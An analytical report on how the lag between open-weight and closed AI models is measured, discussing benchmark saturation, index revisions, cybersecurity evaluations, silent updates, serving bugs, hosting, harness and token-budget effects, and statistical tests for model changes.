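| Mythos finishes training (assumed), mid-February | about 262 | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's employees can use Mythos Preview, 24 February | 253 | 8.3 |
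| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 211 | 6.9 |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 148 | 4.9 |

The first three rows depend on Mythos Preview being at least as capable as Fable 5. This is plausible, since scaling01 gives them ECI scores of about 161 and 160, but the Mythos score is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index. Employees also may not have had the final model in February.

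Hidden models affect the backward-looking lag only once open models get near their level. Mythos Preview made no difference to scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, because K3 scored well below it. But Mythos Preview immediately widened the capability gap and set the target for the forward-looking lag. Epoch AI's index leaves out hidden models that lack enough public results, which is one reason Epoch AI gives for why its estimate may be too low.

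Open models also have more than one release date. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights on 27 July. K3's lag would be 84 days if measured to the launch of the service, instead of 95 if measured to the release of the weights. The weights date is the right one for tracking what people can download and run, but the service date is better for tracking what Moonshot can build.

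Moonshot must also have finished training K3 before it launched the service. Counting closed models from the end of training but open models from release adds the closed developer's delay between training and release to the lag, but ignores the open developer's delay. A fair comparison of what developers can build would need the dates when both finished training, which are rarely public.

One objection to measuring lags by release date is that American developers now spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, which would make open models seem to catch up faster than they do. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, and that GPT-4's was 104 days longer than the one they assume for Mythos. If their dates are right, testing delays cannot explain why open models seem to catch up faster now than they did with GPT-4. But two models are not enough to establish a trend,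 and the Mythos date is a guess.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several other estimates use variants of the same calculations. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, looked up when closed models had reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while the closed leader, Fable 5, scored 60. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, looked up dates separately on each of 18 benchmarks and averaged the lags.

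Cloutier and colleagues chose a set of closed models and measured how long it took an open model to overtake each one on a set of tests for AI agents. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

The table gives the main general-purpose estimates in order of date and leaves out those for single fields such as cybersecurity.

| Source | Method | Date | Lag in months |
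|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over score levels since 2023 | October 2025 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| CAISI | Own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched to an earlier model | April 2026 | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days in 2026 | May 2026 | 4, or 6 without ties |
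| yaroslavvb | Dates on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Dborin | Dates on 18 benchmarks, averaged | June 2026 | just under 5 |
| scaling01 | ECI, Chinese against American models | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time for an open model to pass a chosen closed one | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | September 2026 | about 4.4 |
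| Raschka | Dates on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 3.1, or 2.1 at release |

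## Changing benchmarks and the choice of domain

The lag estimates from 2025 and 2026 come from different tests and different calculations. Evaluators keep replacing tests as models improve, and each replacement can change the measured gap even if the models stay the same.

### Scores near the ceiling

In the simple item response formula, even if one model is always one unit of ability ahead of another, their scores depend on how hard the test is.

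| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for both | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| Medium | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| Very easy for both | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

If an evaluator keeps the same test while open and closed models improve at the same speed, the gap in points first widens and then almost disappears. Counting back to the date when a closed model reached the open model's score should avoid this problem, because the stronger model still scores higher near the ceiling, but the count becomes very sensitive to chance there. On a test with 500 questions, the 23-point gap is nearly eight times its standard error, while the 1.1-point gap is only 1.6 times. With a gap that small, a few lucky answers could match an open model with a much newer closed one.

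Results for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, may show how the choice of benchmark affects the apparent gap between models. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who looked only at these scores would think the gap had closed. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

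Ho (2026) noted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that CyberGym was already close to saturated when Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview. But scores in the mid-80s would be a true ceiling only if many of the remaining tasks were faulty or impossible. GLM-5.3 may also just be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

### Nine versions in one year

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests. It drops tests that have become too easy and adds harder ones, so a score of 50 means different things at different times. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026, four of which began in September. Every test in v4.0, introduced in January, had been changed or dropped by the time v5.0 came out in October.

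VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or less on v4.0, after scoring up to 73 on the previous version. Smaller drops than this are easier to mistake for a decline in AI. In April, Kimi K2.6 and a model from Xiaomi shared the best open-weight score of 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June the company moved to v4.1, on which GLM-5.2 led the open models with 51. The top score fell because the index had changed, not because open models had got worse. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) gives V4 Pro's score on v4.1 as 44, so the revision alone lowered that model's score by 8 points.

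Even a patch can change the measured lag between open and closed models. For v4.1.1 in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer models for grading answers, and scores rose slightly. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison that month implies a score of 53 for GLM-5.2, up from 51. Closed models had gained about 3 points a month on v4.1 between March and June, so comparing an open model's new score with closed models' old ones would make the lag look about three weeks too short.

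The weights matter too, because few models are equally good at everything. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general abilities in v5.0. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, which is 26.0. With the v4.1 weights, which favoured work by agents, the same scores would give about 27.2.

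The company's Progress Index, which Raschka used to measure the lag, is less affected by such revisions. It uses item response theory to account for each test's difficulty, so adding a hard test doesn't lower every model's score. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress and the Intelligence Index for current rankings. The Progress Index still depends on the company's choice of tests, so it cannot show a lag in abilities that none of them measure.

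Keeping an index stable can also leave outdated tests in it. When it announced v4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index steady during several major launches. By September, one of the tests it had kept, the science quiz GPQA Diamond, was saturated.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

In their August article for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras instead of trying to put every model on one scale. They chose about four benchmarks for each era and measured how long open models took to overtake the era's first leading closed model. They gave two starting points for the current era because experts prefer Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. In the table, the time for the first era starts with OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

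| Era | Typical tests | Closed model | Open model that overtook it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | School mathematics, trivia, short programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Software engineering, web research | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
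| Agentic | The same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

They concluded that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and called the trend "remarkably consistent". The method has several strengths. They ran most of the tests themselves, used fixed versions of the closed models, and set up open models with the software and hardware in use when those models were released. Using separate benchmarks for each era also avoids the worst effects of saturation.

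But three eras give only two ratios. The second wait was half as long as the first. The third was 56% as long as the second if the third era starts with Opus 4.5, and 71% if it starts with GPT-5.2. These figures fit repeated halving, but they also fit a lag levelling off at around five months.

The first wait may also be overestimated. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the composite, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker open model may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. If one had done so three months earlier, the first wait would have been 14 months, and the second would have been 61% as long as the first.

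A shorter wait also doesn't have to mean that open developers were catching up faster. At the start of the first era, Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 trailed o1-preview by only 12.1, so open models had a smaller gap to close. Points from different eras are only loosely comparable, though, because Cloutier and colleagues set the best result in each era to 100 and scaled the others in proportion.

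That scaling can also change which of two models is ahead. Suppose model A scores 40% and 80% on two tests, and model B scores 50% and 65%. If the best scores so far are 50% and 80%, A's scaled average is 90 and B's is 90.6. If a new model then scores 100% on the first test, A's average falls to 70 and B's to 65.6, which puts A ahead although neither model has changed.

Other tests give different catch-up times for the same models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used the 19 tasks of WeirdML. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model, including the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, had caught up with o1 on these tasks. yaroslavvb put DeepSeek V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, 9.8 months behind. In SemiAnalysis's composite, DeepSeek V3 nearly equalled GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about seven and a half months earlier.

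The strongest reason for doubt comes from Cloutier and colleagues themselves, who write that Kimi K3 may score above Claude Fable 5 on their composite but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. If the composite is right, K3 was less than two months behind when Moonshot released its weights, compared with 95 days on Raschka's measure. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5 scored 60. Even among the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, scaling01 counted only 12 on which K3 beat Fable 5.

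Their preference alone is weak evidence, since they attribute part of it to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code. But two independent comparisons agree, so the composite probably overstates K3's capabilities. Open models do seem to have matched the first closed model of each era sooner than before, but three hand-picked starting points are too few to show that the time will halve again.

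### When the important tasks change

A shorter lag on established tasks may be a poor guide to the lag on new ones. Lambert argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (April 2026) that the focus of benchmarking changes every 12 to 18 months, and that a single number for the gap hides this. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, developers concentrated on chat, mathematics and simple code. By 2025 they had moved on to complex programming and simple agent tasks. Lambert expected the next focus to be specialised work in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare.

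Lambert thought open models would struggle to keep up in newer fields, partly because of data. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but much of the material needed to train a model for professional work is private. A few leading American companies pay very high prices for new data and training environments, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Developers who follow them, often in China, can buy the same material later at a steep discount. This helps them catch up on established tasks, but they still get to new ones late. Lambert acknowledged that there was very little evidence yet about the newer fields.

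This is compatible with much of SemiAnalysis's account, in which closed developers also jump ahead at the start of each era. If the important tasks changed every 12 to 18 months, and open models needed six months to match the first closed model that did them well, open models would spend a third to a half of each cycle behind even that first model. An evaluator would find a long lag just after switching to new tasks and a short one late in the cycle.

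The evidence since April is mixed. In July, *Kimi K3*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, judged that K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1. In September, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top places when Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, a test built from office projects that last several weeks. But Moonshot and Z.ai still ranked above Google on the index that included this test, so the new tasks had not pushed the open developers far down.

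### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, provides the best evidence that the lag depends on the type of task. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, ranging in difficulty from 18 that need little specialist knowledge to eight for experts. It also tested them in simulated computer networks, where they had to complete a long series of steps on their own. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

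On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the 32-step network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The same evaluator tested the same model both times, so the difference in lag must come from the tests or from chance. Anthropic released these consecutive versions of Opus ten weeks apart, so a small change in performance could shift the estimated lag by more than two months.

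AISI reports an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but its lag in the 32-step network was more than seven months, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it used fewer networks and could not tell whether a stalled model lacked security skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The networks had no active defenders,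 which makes them easier to attack than well-protected real ones.

AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That finding is consistent with a four-month lag on short tasks, which would put GLM-5.2 level with closed models from February, before the April jumps.

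In October, Barry reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which puts results from many security benchmarks on one scale. This is longer than AISI's lag, probably because the two were counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October. AISI counted back from each open model's release. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Counted from then, Barry's lag would be about 4 to 5 months, well within AISI's range.

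The two organisations also tested different models with different tasks. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Ho describes Epoch's index as mostly tests of that kind, whereas AISI's short tasks cover a wider mix of security skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3. They compare a type of ability that both models have, which does not mean that the models are equally good at it.

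The table lists lags for particular domains. The estimate based on task length comes from a study, described in *Import AI 452*, that rated tasks by how long human experts need to complete them.

| Domain | Measure | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Cybersecurity | Length of task | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
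| Cybersecurity | Epoch's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7, counted from October |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch's test with photographs | Best open models | about 7 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which asked models to reason about 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. All but one of these lags exceed Epoch's general lag of four months, but they also differ in method and date. Only AISI's two rows come close to isolating the effect of the task.

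### Keeping measurements comparable

Evaluators can keep some tasks unchanged when they replace the rest. datamager explains that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, does this by repeating a small set of anchor questions whose difficulty is already known. AISI similarly used only 70 short tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. As a check, it ran the full set with a token limit 20 times as high, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

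Anchors have to be numerous and varied. V4 Pro lost 8 points when Artificial Analysis moved from v4.0 to v4.1, but adding 8 points to every v4.1 score would not recover the old scale, because a model better suited to the new tests would have lost less. Anchor tasks also saturate eventually, so evaluators need to introduce replacements while the old tasks still separate models.

Another solution is to run old models on the new test. The WeirdML comparison did this for every major model its creators could find, back to GPT-4, but they had to use GPT-4's June 2023 version, the earliest still available that could handle enough text. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on a physics test when it improved the grading for v5.0.1. Re-running works less well over long periods, since early models score close to zero on hard new tests.

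Reporting each domain separately makes it harder to mistake a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the models. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's results in mathematics, software engineering, and science and knowledge separately from its results in cybersecurity. But each result then rests on fewer questions. The science portion of the Intelligence Index v5.0.1 consists of 70 tasks carried out by agents and 40 physics problems. Each physics problem is worth 2.5 points on its test, so an estimate of the lag in science alone would be much noisier than one for the whole index.

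## Model updates, hosting and test settings

Two scores listed under the same model name on an unchanged test can differ because the underlying model has changed or because a different company is running it. Scores also depend on how long testers let a model reason, which tools they give it and how they score refusals. The measured gap between open and closed models narrows when any of these factors lowers a closed model's score and widens when one lowers an open model's score.

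### Updates behind a fixed name

In the best-known case, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four.

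Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. In the first version of the study, every number the models were asked to classify was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. They also noted that the June version had lost marks for code because it added explanatory text around its programs, and that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

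The current version of the study includes 500 composite numbers and still shows the drop. This may not answer the objection, because many of those composites are easy to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A program that labeled these composite and everything else prime would score 83.7%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. GPT-4 may not have used that shortcut, but a score of 84% is poor evidence that it could test for primes.

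GPT-4 also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a second task in the study, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, and a switch from one guess to the other can't explain that drop. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had added 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June, so without it the March version scored about 27% and the June version about 32%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped doing the step-by-step reasoning that made the March version accurate, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

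GPT-4's baseline score drops either way if the prompt stays the same. The change was also far larger than ordinary randomness would explain. On the counting task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues repeated the questions on a single version, only 2.8% or 7.0% of the answers differed.

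Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots. Someone who requests a model by a general name may not know that it has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API name on two occasions, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

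Silent updates can make the measured lag too long or too short. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and improves it in April under the same name. If a tester runs it in May and dates the score to January, closed models will seem to have reached that level up to three months too early, so the measured lag will be up to three months too long. If the April update lowers the score instead, the January model will look weaker than it was, and the measured lag may be too short.

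Snapshots avoid this problem until the developer retires them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months. Once a closed model is retired, nobody can run it on a new test, as they still could with open weights. If it would have been the first to reach some score on that test, its absence makes the measured lag too short.

### Faults on the developer's own servers

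Even a fixed snapshot can give worse answers if the software that runs it has a fault. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*).

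Different problems followed in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces them to three changes in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and two related products. The table lists both sets of incidents. The 2025 dates come from Anthropic's status notes, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, and from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

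| Period | Problem | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August–4 September 2025 | Serving bug, worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 |
| 26 August–5 September 2025 | Separate serving bug | Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3 |
| 56.5 hours in 2025 | Serving bug | Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| 4 March–7 April 2026 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March–10 April 2026 | Bug deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
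| 16–20 April 2026 | Instruction to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

At least one of the 2026 problems was present on all but about six days between 4 March and 20 April. These problems did not affect the API, so a tester who used Claude Code as the harness might have recorded a lower score for the same model than one who sent questions straight to it. The 2025 bugs were in the serving system, so choosing a different harness would not have avoided them.

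Such faults probably have a small average effect on short quizzes. In the worst hour of 2025, a model that normally scores 80% would have lost at most 13 points, even if every affected answer became wrong. Tests of agents are more vulnerable, because one task can take dozens of requests. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, about 40% of tasks with 50 requests will include at least one bad response. The agent may recover from the bad response or build on the mistake.

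Faults like these are hard to notice, even for the developer. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the 2026 problems, and weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Outside testers often have less information. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. In the first notice, OpenAI did not say whether answers had become worse or only slower, so a tester who ran the model that morning could not tell from it whether to repeat the test.

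All of these faults lower a closed model's score, so they narrow the measured gap. They affect the lag only if the faulty run determines the date when closed models first reached a given level.

### Refusals and substitute models

Safety filters can change a closed model's score even when nothing has malfunctioned. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. If evaluators leave out a closed model for this reason, they may compare open models with a weaker closed one and underestimate the gap.

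Counting refusals as failures can reverse the order of two models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested versions of the closed models without their system-level filters. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If a filter had blocked half of Opus 4.8's work and CAISI had scored that half as zero, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 19% and ranked below GLM-5.2.

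Some services pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a blocked request and have Opus 4.8 answer it. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 for its Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included these answers in the score.

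The table shows how Fable 5's score of 60 and its lead over GLM-5.2 would have changed under other rules, assuming that all tasks carried equal weight and that Opus 4.8 earned half the available marks on the tasks it took over.

| Rule for blocked tasks | Fable 5's score | Lead over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | 60 | 9 |
| Count them as failures | 56 | 5 |
| Leave them out | about 61 | about 10, if GLM-5.2's score stayed the same |

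The backward-looking lag would not change, because GLM-5.2 matched the older GPT-5.4.

The right scoring rule depends on what the score is for. For someone choosing a product, the useful score includes the substitute's answers, because customers get those answers too. That score is a poor measure of what Anthropic can build, so a tester who wants to find that out needs access without the filters, as CAISI had.

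Substitution is harder to track when a model works as an agent. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including web pages and files. A page the agent opens halfway through a task could therefore trigger a switch, and the score would then combine the work of two models. Testers need to log which model gave each response.

Open models sometimes refuse tasks too, but testers can usually get around the refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, mainly those that required working out how a compiled program works, so AISI repeated the request a few times.

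### The same open weights on different servers

Epoch AI tested several popular open models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, running each model through different hosting companies. Every model's score differed between hosts. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

Some of the differences come from changes to the model. Hosts often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs more cheaply. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probabilities of the next word. Other differences come from the surrounding software. A chat template puts special markers around each message to match the format used in training, and a host with an outdated template gives the model text in an unfamiliar format. To use a tool, a model writes a structured request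 that the host's software must recognise. If the software doesn't recognise it, the tool never runs, and the task may fail even though the model made the right choice.

Test settings can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI reached some hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning-effort setting was not passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Anyone who published the "high" result would have mislabelled it. Some hosts also set length limits too low for GPQA Diamond, which gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer properly.

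The largest difference that Epoch AI cites comes from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. On tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard format that OpenAI introduced. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its own API, but a large effect is plausible. If an interface drops the model's earlier reasoning between steps, the agent may no longer have a record of why it took them, as happened in Claude Code in March.

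Epoch AI explains that the APIs run by open models' developers, though the obvious place to test those models, often offer weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts, which matters when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* reports that METR, Epoch AI and the maintainers of WeirdML use third-party hosts for private tests so that developers in China do not receive the questions.

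This arrangement probably makes open models' lag on private tests look too long, because closed models avoid most hosting faults. If closed models gain 2 points a month on a private test, those faults would have to lower open models' scores by about 8 points to explain the full four-month difference the analysis found between private and public benchmarks. A bad host could lower scores that much, but careful testers would probably notice. Epoch AI, for example, normally reruns failed requests until the errors are gone before it publishes a score. Hosting is therefore more likely to explain a small part of the difference than all of it.

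The problem is worst just after a release. Epoch AI found that hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Evaluators want to publish results soon after a model comes out, when its hosts are most likely to have bugs.

CAISI avoids other companies' servers by downloading the weights and running them itself. For GLM-5.2 it used an 8-bit version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check for mistakes, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. That rules out large faults but not small ones, since CAISI's score on GPQA Diamond had a standard error of 2 points. The check would probably also miss errors in tool calls, because neither test normally involves tools.

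With this set-up, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. So a substantial lag remains when the evaluator controls the hosting.

### Harness, reasoning effort and token budget

The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between about 55% and 72% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's tests, depending on which of three scaffolds they used. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds generally matter more for weaker models, so a poor scaffold shared by all models is likely to widen the gap between weaker and stronger ones.

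Testers can use one standard scaffold for every model, or give each model the product built for it, such as Claude Code. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks measuring frontier capabilities requires the leading products. If a comparison gives closed models their own products and open models a generic tool, part of the measured gap will come from the products. Tailoring the scaffold to each model is also risky, because testers may keep adjusting it until the score on that particular test goes up.

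Collections of published scores mix these approaches. Ho and colleagues note that the external results in Epoch AI's data were generally not run with the same scaffold for different models on the same benchmark. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. A chart that took open models' scores from CAISI and closed models' scores from their developers would make the gap between them look too wide.

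Prompt wording usually matters less than the harness, but not always. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI could not distinguish those differences from chance. But in CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Near the top of a test, a loss of that size greatly reduces the odds of a correct answer. A fall from 97% to 90%, for example, cuts them from about 32:1 to 9:1. CAISI's capability scale counts a tenfold change in odds as 400 points, so on mathematics alone the fall would be worth about 220 points.

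Companies can change a model's reasoning effort without changing its weights. In early February 2026, Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task (Fortune, 2026). A month later, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code. It had found that medium effort was slightly less capable on most tasks but much faster, and most users kept the default. A tester who kept the default would have measured a slightly smaller gap, while one who set the effort by hand would have been unaffected.

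The token budget limits how much work an agent can do before the tester stops it. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified problem, calculated as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input is far larger than the new text it reads. If it writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and has a total input of 10 million, it has used 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens. A model that writes at length before each action would reach the limit after fewer steps. If open models need more tokens for the same work, a tight budget widens the gap.

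This effect may sometimes be small, since AISI's comparisons came out the same with a limit 20 times as high. But AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, and open models are cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, GLM-5.2 could run for about 185 million tokens and V4 Pro for about 7 billion. Comparing the models at equal cost would narrow the gap if the open models could use the extra tokens. They might not be able to, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled.

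### Testing whether a model has changed

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 independent answers from each version of the model. Finding out whether the model's output has changed at all takes far fewer answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. The tester gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, and collects several answers from each. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and then calculates

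distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups.

Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, two of its answers should also match at about 20 positions, and so should a service answer and a reference answer. The distance is then about 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If the service's answers match each other at 24 positions but match the reference answers at only 18, the distance is 20 + 24 − (2 × 18) = 8. To check whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is 8 or more.

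In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Watermarking changes word choices so that software can later recognise the text.) It was much worse at detecting the milder rounding from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between models, except within the Llama family, where the detection rate for some pairs was about 75%.

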